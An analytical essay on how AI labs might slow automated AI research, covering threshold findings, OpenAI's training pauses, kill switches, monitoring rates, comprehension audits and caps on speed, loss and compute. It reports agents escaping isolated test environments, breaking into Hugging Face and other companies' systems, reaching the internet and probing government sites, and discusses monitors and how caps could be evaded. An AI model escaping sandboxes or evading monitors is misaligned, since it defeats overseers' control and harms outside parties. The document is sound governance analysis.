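If AI alone must produce the full doubling, total progress would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate, and the threshold is not met at METR's central estimate. If progress only needs to have roughly doubled, with AI plausibly the main reason, Anthropic was at or very close to the threshold. Cotra, who had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, takes the second reading and concluded on November 6 that the company had already crossed the threshold.

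### Anthropic meets its threshold

Anthropic reached the same conclusion within days, though on different grounds. In its prospectus for going public, it first warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment of November 10, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it said it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

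The day before, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 had found that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Mowshowitz objected strongly to that finding, which came so soon after METR's assessment. Zinner points out that both of Anthropic's statements can be true, because the system card covers one model and the prospectus covers the company's expected progress. The policy counts both observed and expected acceleration toward the threshold. Since measurements lag behind the research, a company that waited for proof would probably cross the threshold months before it noticed.

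Under version 3 of Anthropic's policy, the main consequence of crossing the threshold is a more comprehensive Risk Report. The report gives the public and outside reviewers more to examine, but it does not limit the models or chips available to Anthropic's researchers. The commitment to delay also does not apply while Anthropic continues to rate the risk from automated research as low.

Version 2.2 would have required security against theft by states. Anthropic probably lacked it, judging by what it had admitted about Mythos 5 in June, so under that policy a finding like the one in November might have forced the company to choose between stopping and breaking its promise.

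## Reviews, halts and pauses in a lab's own work

OpenAI twice stopped some training of its most capable models in the summer and autumn of 2026, each time because of a safety problem. It resumed most of the work after strengthening its safeguards. The pauses caused some delay, but that was not their main purpose.

### Two weeks in the summer

In July, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in research jobs where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more limited form, then decided case by case which jobs could restart.

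On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gives this conclusion as one of two reasons for a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It adds that rapid progress in internal research had made the safety work more urgent, but does not describe that progress as a reason to pause by itself.

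The pause covered one kind of training on one group of models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as affecting "some aspects of AI training". During the pause, staff strengthened the research environments, tested them with simulated attacks and extended monitoring to more jobs. OpenAI did not name a test that had to be passed before the two-week pause could end.

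Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had resumed smaller training jobs but was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run because it wanted more evidence that the model would behave as intended. Many Astra jobs were also waiting to move to more secure environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

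### September 20 to October 1

On September 20, an agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline reached the public internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI stopped the run after two and a half hours.

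OpenAI then widened the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It explained in a company report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), that it had assumed in its safety argument that the model could not reach the live internet. It said it would resume after confirming the repair and testing the system further. OpenAI added two independent barriers, and the pause ended on October 1.

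The wider pause may have been shorter than these dates suggest. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI decided to halt development hours after it disclosed some other incidents on Friday, September 25. If so, OpenAI had stopped only the affected run during the first five days.

The pause did not cover less capable models, and researchers could still plan experiments and write code themselves. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

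### At most 25 days

Two weeks plus the 11 days from September 20 to October 1 is 25 days. If all AI development at OpenAI had stopped on those days, the company would have lost

25 / 365 ≈ 7% of a year.

The real loss was smaller because other work continued. As a rough guide, the leader in the two-lab model moves at a speed of 2 with AI and 1 with people alone, so a pause that removes all AI help but leaves people working sets the leader back by half the length of the pause.

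| Assumption | Days lost | Share of a year |
|---|---|---|
| All work stopped during both pauses | 25 | 6.8% |
| All work stopped, but the second pause began on September 25 | 20 | 5.5% |
| People worked through both pauses without AI | 12.5 | 3.4% |
| People worked without AI, and the second pause began on September 25 | 10 | 2.7% |

Even the figure in the last row may be too high, since staff could still use weaker models and improve the training recipe while they waited. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay to pretraining sets progress back by only two or three days, which also suggests a lower figure, although pretraining is a different kind of training.

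These figures cover the announced pauses and leave out the longer hold on the largest run, the time spent moving jobs and the continuing cost of the new safeguards. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the model use it monitors. If such use took up half of a lab's research computing, a fixed stock of chips could do about 91% as much research work as before. With the exponent of 0.45 that Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt, research would then run at

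0.91^0.45 ≈ 96%

of its former pace. A permanent loss of 4% is larger than the loss from both pauses if people kept working. Monitoring is still an internal safety condition, because the loss would shrink if OpenAI found a cheaper way to do it.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its pause in training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage. Even a small disadvantage can matter in a close race. The company now wants labs to adopt common rules so that each knows what its rivals have to do.

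### A review before staff can use a model

OpenAI set out its current arrangements on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains, tests and uses the model in isolation. Staff then use it for their ordinary work, and finally the company offers it to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or cancel a release, according to 日本時事新聞.

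The first review matters most for internal acceleration because, after it, the model can use the internet and work with the company's source code, internal messages and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this access a large change in risk and requires tests of the model's behaviour beforehand.

However, a model can do a lot of work while still in the research stage. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents that it set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. Isolation does not prevent a similar group from doing AI research that needs no outside access. The review may therefore delay ordinary coding help more than it delays large automated experiments.

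On the assumptions used earlier, a three-week review slows a lab by only about 1%, unless the model fails the review. In July, Mowshowitz praised OpenAI in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* for pausing a model's internal deployment while it built new safeguards. Such a pause lasts as long as the repair takes, so nobody can calculate its length in advance.

During the September pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence like those used in other dangerous industries, though OpenAI describes that as something to work towards. A strict safety case requirement would halt any run for which the lab had no convincing argument, but the September incident showed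 that such an argument can depend on a false assumption.

An internal advisory group can examine decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI thus sets the standard and decides whether its own model has met it. In November it also began admitting outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These assessors may be able to tell whether a safety condition holds, but the document does not list the speed of OpenAI's research as a subject of assessment.

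### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

OpenAI has built a central system that can stop any research job in which a model is running. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. Output also stops if the system fails.

The 35 seconds begin only after someone decides to order a stop. In September, the run ended more than two hours after a person began checking the alert. Under OpenAI's August rules, teams were to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. A faster switch removes the technical delay but does not make people decide faster, and the decision can be difficult when a run is expensive and the warning is unclear.

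A halt order makes research safer without slowing it much, because thousands of other jobs can continue. OpenAI's system for tracking and stopping research jobs could also help enforce a pace limit, but OpenAI built it for safety and security problems and would first have to adopt such a limit.

### Models running without their safeguards

Rules for internal use achieve little if a lab switches its safeguards off. Alan Chan, a research fellow at GovAI, told reporters on September 29 that models inside labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed." He thought this was potentially a factor in some recent incidents but did not identify any, according to Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), which reported the remarks on October 2.

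The companies had already acknowledged part of the problem. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the July test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said in July that the Claude models that broke into three companies' systems during tests had been running without the monitoring and classifiers used on public versions.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, says the company had reduced safeguards "to allow for full testing of cyber risks". This is a reasonable defence of turning off refusals, because testers learn little about what a model can do if it declines every dangerous task. But monitoring can run without interfering with a test, so the need for full testing is a poor reason for monitoring to be weak.

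By November, OpenAI reported that it monitored all internal use of frontier models with tools. If so, Chan's description fits the company's practice in July better than its current practice. The wider monitoring makes internal use safer but uses some computing power that could have gone to research.

### Handing the work to agents

People can also lose control of research gradually, without anyone switching off a safeguard. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November study from Apollo Research, uses "handoff" to mean the transfer of AI research to agents until no person does the work, reviews it, sets its direction or authorises major steps.

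Labs have automated the execution of research more than any other part of it. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, and OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

Labs are also automating the review of their AI agents' work. Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two in every thousand records, so people check at most about one in a million of all records this way. At OpenAI, the study puts the share of internal coding sessions escalated for review at between 0.001% and 0.01%. These figures cover safety monitoring. Researchers also look at what agents produce for them day to day, so people see a larger share of the work, but few public figures show how much larger.

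People still set the broad direction of research and approve the largest steps, such as an expensive training run or a release. Claude leads 26% of the work at Anthropic, but a person still approves the output of those tasks, so the study's summary is wrong to treat the figure as a sign that labs are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions. Elsewhere, the study says that consequential decisions to proceed or stop remain under human control.

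Its argument about incentives is stronger. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, a session could finish in a fifth of the time. The overall gain would be smaller, because one person can already run several sessions at once and chips are limited. But as agents get faster, each hour of waiting delays more work, so a lab that keeps people in the process gives up more speed each year and has more reason to remove them.

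### The bare minimum proposal

In 2024, a group of international scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They did not say what counts as meaningful approval. After a two-day workshop with 20 experts, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to make this more specific in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. They recommend four measures in two groups, each with a threshold by which a lab should be ready.

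| Recommendation | Be ready by the time | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the safety-critical details of how the lab trains and tests its AI | Agents automate most internal research | Internal safety condition |
| Detect agents that seriously misuse computing power | Agents automate most internal research | Internal safety condition |
| Tell the home government quickly about potentially catastrophic risks | Agents can dramatically accelerate progress towards catastrophic capabilities | None of the three, but it helps a government respond |
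| Stop people and AI systems from stealing critical software | Agents can dramatically accelerate progress towards catastrophic capabilities | Anti-proliferation safeguard and internal safety condition |

A lab reaches the first threshold when going without AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its researchers and software engineers. Suppose agents multiply research output by m. Losing them would reduce output by a fraction of 1 − 1/m, while losing half the staff would reduce it by about half, so the lab crosses the threshold when m exceeds 2. Kwa's central guess for Anthropic was about 2.5, which implies a 60% loss. Kwa's more cautious estimates, from 1.8 to 2.1, include values both below and above 2. Anthropic may therefore have reached the threshold already, less than two years after Clymer and colleagues warned that most safety practices take over two years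 to prepare.

The second threshold is much higher. Agents would have to reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run. Clymer and colleagues think this may never happen.

The paper calls its thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so crossing either one would not stop any work. A lab that adopted the first recommendation as a firm rule would have to slow down whenever agents changed safety-critical work faster than people could understand it.

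More AI could help a lab meet that rule, within limits. Clymer and colleagues say developers should not rely on AI to judge safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it. Such a reason is hard to find, since Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. If a lab used another AI to interpret the tests, it would need a reason to trust that AI too. AI could help more with the second recommendation, since automated monitors can watch for chip misuse as long as the agents cannot subvert them.

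### Explaining the work without AI

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to the training recipe or an experiment and its conclusions. The people responsible for it then explain it without AI help in a meeting like a thesis defence. Even if the work came from hundreds of agent runs, whoever directed them and accepted the results is responsible for explaining all of it.

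The team needs to thoroughly understand the design, how the implementation behaves and how the work was done, and to be well acquainted with the findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what is generally known in the field. No single person has to know everything, as long as someone on the team understands each important part.

If the team fails, it has to stop developing that work, and nothing that depends on it can be released until the team fixes the problem. Repeated failures suspend the whole unit's permission to release and force it to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal a finding.

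The proposal responds to changes that researchers at the labs have themselves described. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam of OpenAI as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." It also finds that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has grown while human review comments per line have fallen. Comments are an imperfect measure of review, since someone can read code carefully and have nothing to add.

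Because auditors examine only a sample, they would directly stop very little work. Suppose a lab completes 1,000 pieces of work in a quarter and nobody properly understands 300 of them. If auditors examine 20 pieces at random, they would almost certainly find at least one of the 300 (the chance of missing them all is about 0.7^20, or less than 0.1%), but they would directly stop only about six. The rest of the effect would have to come from researchers taking more care because their own work might be audited.

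Taking care to understand all of the work could eventually limit the lab's speed. If understanding a piece of work takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do it, researchers who understand everything can get through at most ten times as much as before. The median respondent in Anthropic's staff poll reported about four times the earlier output, so this limit would still leave room to speed up. It would hold the lab back much more if agents could do the work of hundreds of people.

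A lab could loosen the limit by using more AI, because the ban on AI help applies only during the audit. An agent could write clear explanations and coach the team beforehand. If this halved the time needed to understand the work, the limit would rise from ten times to twenty. But the agent that did the work might teach the team a misleading account, and an auditor who also relied on AI could miss the error. For a lab that can keep improving its explanations, the audits are an internal safety condition, but they would slow the lab once people could not learn any faster.

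## Caps on speed, computing power or capability

Reviews, audits and halts slow a lab as a side effect. A rule meant to slow a lab has to restrict something an auditor can measure, such as the rate of progress, the date staff start using a model, the model's ability, or the chips used for research. The ways a lab can get around the rule depend on which of these it restricts.

### A speed limit set by the lab

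Under Davidson's speed limit, a lab works out how fast it can safely improve its AI with its present procedures, then promises in its safety policy to go no faster. Davidson's reasons are that faster progress means the lab has to repeat its tests more often, outside overseers have less time for each decision, and an employee who sees colleagues break the policy may have no time to raise the alarm.

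Davidson leaves the limit to the lab but suggests measuring speed by how quickly the computing power needed to train a model of fixed ability falls. Suppose this requirement used to halve every year, an eightfold reduction over three years. If the lab now achieves the same reduction in 18 months, its software progress is twice as fast. Davidson would have the lab pause at that point if AI is plausibly the cause, unless the lab's protective measures are in place. At three times the old pace, which Davidson considers extremely dangerous, the requirement halves every four months. It then falls eightfold in a year, which is roughly equivalent to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 without any extra chips.

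This measurement covers only software. A lab that tracked nothing else could still speed up by buying more chips, so a limit on overall capability would need a broader measure. The lab also decides for itself what speed is safe, and it has a commercial reason to favor a higher one.

The exception for a demonstrably less cautious competitor could matter more than the limit. Davidson does not say who would assess the evidence that a competitor is less cautious. For an American lab, the obvious competitor is a Chinese lab. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage over China is about nine times as much AI computing power, and that this leads to faster research as AI does more of the work. If so, an American lab could slow down considerably before a Chinese rival gave it grounds to use the exception. Parrack considers several ways this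 could go wrong, including a failure of export controls or a decision by China to pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that slowing the American frontier also slows Chinese labs, because they have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. Neither argument addresses a race between two American labs, each of which could cite the other as the less cautious competitor.

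### A wait before a new model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a narrower rule as part of a future law. A frontier lab that finished a significantly stronger model would have to wait before using it to improve later models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could make it much longer. The lab could use the model for other work in the meantime.

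Suppose a lab takes 120 days to produce each generation of models, and a 75-day wait stops all progress towards the next one. A generation then takes 195 days, and the number of generations a year falls by

1 − 120/195 ≈ 38%.

That is the most such a wait could slow this lab. The 120 days may already include some testing before staff can use the new model, and the wait can overlap with that testing. Researchers can also keep using the previous model during the wait. In the next table, testing takes 45 days and research with the previous model runs at 80% of full speed.

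| Case | Days per generation | Generations a year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 120 | 3.0 | None |
| 75-day wait, with no progress during it | 195 | 1.9 | 38% |
| 45 days of the wait overlap with testing | 150 | 2.4 | 20% |
| The older model carries on the work | 135 | 2.7 | 11% |
| Both | 126 | 2.9 | 5% |

A wait slows a lab more when each model is a much better researcher than the last. If the older model supported only half the speed, a wait with no overlap would cut the number of generations by 24% instead of 11%. A wait barely affects a lab whose AI adds little to research.

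Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the medians of wide ranges. Lifland also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, and calls this generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab could make a series of small improvements and claim that none of them started a new wait.

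*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a forum post by elifland and romeo (2026), describes a version that is harder to evade in this way. A lab could use a model for AI research only if the model was no more capable than those the lab had trained a set number of months earlier. The number of releases would then not matter, though someone would still have to measure capability. A stricter version, a freeze, bars any model above a fixed capability level from AI research.

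Anthropic's voluntary trial uses a much shorter delay. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not apply it to research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". In the example above, a 14-day delay would reduce the number of generations by 10% if all work stopped, and by about 2% if work continued with the older model. Anthropic could use the new model immediately for work it classed as safety research, even if that work also made later models more capable.

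In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate. Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of ability. The six waits would then total at most 84 days. Lifland also wants far more, but calls the trial non-negligible and sees some value in practising the technique.

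### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit on capability needs a number for how capable a model is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining and before any later training. Suppose a model reads four fragments of text and, just before each one, gives the fragment that actually follows a probability of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Its perplexity is

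(1 / (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.1))^(1/4) = 100^(1/4) ≈ 3.2.

A perplexity of 3.2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 3.2 equally likely fragments. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.15 here.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on company code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. That is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1, so a small change in loss can accompany a very large change in what models can do.

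Pachocki published these figures on November 22, 2026, and proposed that labs agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. Labs would not cross a limit until they met a set milestone for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their reason for limiting even well-behaved AI: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." These limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

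This kind of limit works partly as an internal safety condition, because a lab that reached the monitoring milestone early would lose no time. It would slow a lab if safety work took longer than the next gain in capability, which is the situation Pachocki expects it to guard against. It would also cover unreleased models, since a lab can measure a model's loss before its staff use the model for anything.

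The pace of progress would largely determine how soon the limit took effect. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Labs that set a limit 0.05 below their current loss would take more than two years to reach it at the old rate and under four months at the new one. Safety researchers would have to meet the milestone within that time to avoid a stop.

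### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 with Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Loss does not register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, gives these examples, with capability scores from Anthropic's own index:

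| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below o1 and o3. A limit on loss that permitted GPT-4o would also have permitted o1, and a limit even slightly below GPT-4o's loss would have permitted o3 too. The 22-point gap in score between GPT-4o and o3 equals about nine months of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss.

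A lab can also change a model's loss without changing what the finished model can do, by altering the mix of training data or the format of the test. For example, it could leave some kinds of code out of pretraining and teach them later. The base model would then predict the company's code badly and stay within the limit, but the final model would still write code well.

Kaplan's third objection is that a lab that could not lower its loss any further would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Citing Anthropic's post, Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that labs could look for better ways to train while the limit held, and would then advance quickly once it moved.

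Each lab also measures loss on its own code, so a score of 0.8 at OpenAI does not mean the same as 0.8 at Anthropic. An outside body could solve this by testing every lab's base model on the same secret text. The Rupture Brief reports that neither OpenAI proposal names an outside verifier. Kaplan raises the idea of embedding evaluators in the labs.

These objections seriously weaken the case for a limit on loss alone. Pachocki had already proposed using other measurements too, and Kaplan wants to measure overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A lab would find it harder to game all of these at once. But a limit with several measures needs a rule for cases where they conflict, and the labs have not settled on one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher's argument that loss is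 still a better basis for a limit than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently.

### Caps on computing power

The simplest cap on computing power applies to a single training run. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that governments writing AI laws largely assumed that larger pretraining runs lead to stronger AI, even as companies turned to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. That assumption now looks even weaker. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A cap of 10^26 operations per run would not have stopped these models, some of which advanced the frontier.

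Automated research would further weaken a cap on computing power by speeding up efficiency gains. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, a training run at the cap a year from now would match a run twice as large today. If efficiency improved three times as fast, it would match a run eight times as large, so the cap would have to fall by seven eighths each year to keep ability constant.

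Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose to cap the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research. Each company would log every job on its chips and sort the jobs by purpose, and an independent auditor would check the results. In their example, a lab cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. The lab could soften the loss by selling much of the computing power it took from research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They do not think a year is enough to make AI safe and would use it to set up a more durable system.

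The exponent of 0.45 that Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt gives some idea of the immediate effect. If a lab's share for capabilities falls from 64% to 15% and researchers' output stays the same, research runs at

(15/64)^0.45 ≈ 52%

of its earlier pace. The true slowdown would be larger because AI agents need the same chips. But a cap on a share loosens as the company grows. If the lab's total computing power tripled, 15% of it would be 70% of the amount it originally used for capabilities, and the same formula would put the pace at 85% of the original.

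The lab could also get back to running all its old experiments under the cap by cutting the computing power each one needs by a factor of about 4.3. If requirements halve every year, that takes about two years, but if they halve every four months, it takes less than nine months. Agents can find such savings by writing faster code, testing ideas at a smaller scale, or choosing better experiments. The lab would still be behind where it would have been without the cap, because it could have applied the same savings to far more chips.

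A third possible cap would limit only the computing power that AI agents use for research. It targets internal acceleration most directly, but on its own it would be easy to weaken. A lab could distill its best agent into a model that needs less computing power and run more copies, or use the chips it saved for experiments. Larsen and Dean close the second route by counting agents, experiments and training against a single budget. They also count answers to customers if the lab later trains on them. Their definition covers any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, so a lab could not avoid the cap by giving a project a safety purpose.

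| What the cap covers | How automated research could get round it |
|---|---|
| Operations in one training run | Better algorithms, more reinforcement learning, improvements to the software around the model |
| Share of chips for all capabilities research | Smaller and better-chosen experiments, growth in the company's total stock of chips |
| Chips for research agents only | Cheaper distilled agents, agents rented from another company |

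A lab could also break any of these rules on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even requiring labs to wait before using a model internally depends on verified accounts of computing power, since a lab could otherwise run the forbidden model on hidden machines. In the longer web version of their plan, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic audit would not be reliable against a company determined to cheat, and suggest that further measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all computing power, a lab that reported 15% might be using 21%, or two fifths more than allowed.

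In their comparison, elifland and romeo judge such caps to be about as good as deployment lags or slightly better, and they favour using both. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag offers more structural, long-term benefits.

### Where safety research gets its chips

Some economists question whether safety requires slowing frontier AI development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. Giving safety research more computing power delays new capabilities if that power comes from capability research, but not if it comes from customers. A rule that only requires more computing power for safety is therefore not a limit on pace unless it also specifies where that power must come from.

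In Gan's baseline, moving chips from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. This is a serious argument against caps, although a 51% risk would still be too high. The argument also depends on extra chips improving safety as much as the model assumes. If the field is short of good ideas or of time to study each new model, taking chips from customers would achieve much less.

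### When progress feeds on itself

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates self-acceleration from progress that is merely fast, using a number much like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = (gain × closure) / hardening.

Gain is how much a better AI researcher raises the productivity of later research. Closure is the fraction of that increase that reaches the next model after testing, review and training. Hardening is how quickly further progress gets more difficult. If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. If R is below 1, the improvements shrink with each cycle, although AI may still speed up research a good deal.

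In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the gain is 3. At the start, half the help gets through and hardening is 2, so R = 3 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.75. A fifth of the way to the limit of current methods, 88% gets through and hardening is 2.5, so R rises to about 1.06 and progress feeds on itself. Halfway there, almost all the help gets through, but hardening has reached 4 and R falls to about 0.74. A rule that reduced the gain from 3 to 2.5 would keep R below 1 throughout.

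In this model, delay, the time an improvement takes to return as better research, determines how fast the effects compound but does not change R. When research is very fast, an initial gain grows by a factor of about R in each cycle. With R = 1.5 and a six-month cycle, it grows about fivefold in two years. Adding 75 days to each cycle reduces that to a little over threefold.

Burtsev does not assess the caps described above, but the model suggests where each would act:

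| Limit | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Speed limit | Holds down the overall rate, whatever is driving it |
| Wait before a model helps build the next | Lengthens the delay; R stays the same |
| Limit on loss or capability | Stops progress at a level; R stays the same below it |
| Cap on a training run | Restricts which models the lab can build, until better algorithms need less computing power |
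| Cap on experiments | Lowers the basic speed of research, and R too if AI's ideas have to queue for chips |
| Cap on research agents | Lowers the gain, so it can bring R below 1 |

By this account, a cap on agents is the most likely to stop self-amplification, but it is also one of the easiest to evade. Cutting research effort alone slows progress but doesn't change R, so the feedback continues. In the model, the feedback eventually ends because AI research gets harder, and none of the caps makes it harder. A new training method that made progress easier could restart the feedback.

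In Burtsev's scenarios, the time AI takes to go from broadly human-level to far beyond it depends heavily on the gain: 72 years without feedback, about 12 years with a gain of 3, and less than six months with a gain of 15. Burtsev chose the gain and the hardening rate for illustration because nobody has measured either, so these figures are not forecasts. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed does not establish whether R is above 1.

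The model also shows a limit of rules that bind one lab. Suppose two labs each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements through papers, shared tools and hired staff. Together they have an R of 1.1, so progress feeds on itself across the industry even though neither lab would reach that point alone. Reducing the exchange to 0.2 would lower the total to 0.9. Barriers between labs could therefore slow the frontier when ideas flow both ways. This effect is absent from the two-lab model because its leader learns nothing from its follower.

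### Whether to start when a rival might

A lab deciding whether to accept a cap has to consider what its rival will do. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) models this as a game in which two players each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage r to both players. If both start, the damage might add up to 2r, or stay at r because the danger is the same whoever triggers it.

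The table gives one player's payoffs in two of Conitzer's cases:

| Player's choice and rival's choice | Damage adds up, r = 3/4 | Damage does not add up, r = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both start | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Only this player starts | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| Only the rival starts | −3/4 | −3/2 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 |

The case with r = 3/4 is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither started than that both did. An agreement would need penalties, because a player could gain by cheating even if certain that the other would keep it.

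The case with r = 3/2 is a Stag Hunt, a game in which the best choice is to do what the other player does. If the rival starts, the damage will happen anyway, so holding back only gives up the benefit. If the rival holds back, starting is a mistake. Two players who trust each other can therefore both hold back without any penalty, and a cap that each can verify may be enough.

At r = 1/4, starting is worthwhile and both players gain from it. At r = 3/2 with damage that adds up, starting hurts a player more than it helps, even if the rival has already started. The argument that "they will do it anyway" therefore justifies starting only if a second player's start adds little danger.

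Conitzer compares the Stag Hunt to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone. But if one does, the other may as well light one too, because the house will burn down anyway. They could both end up lighting candles out of habit, if they had always lit small ones safely and then the shops sold only large ones. AI labs have similarly raced for years with less dangerous systems, so each may expect the others to carry on.

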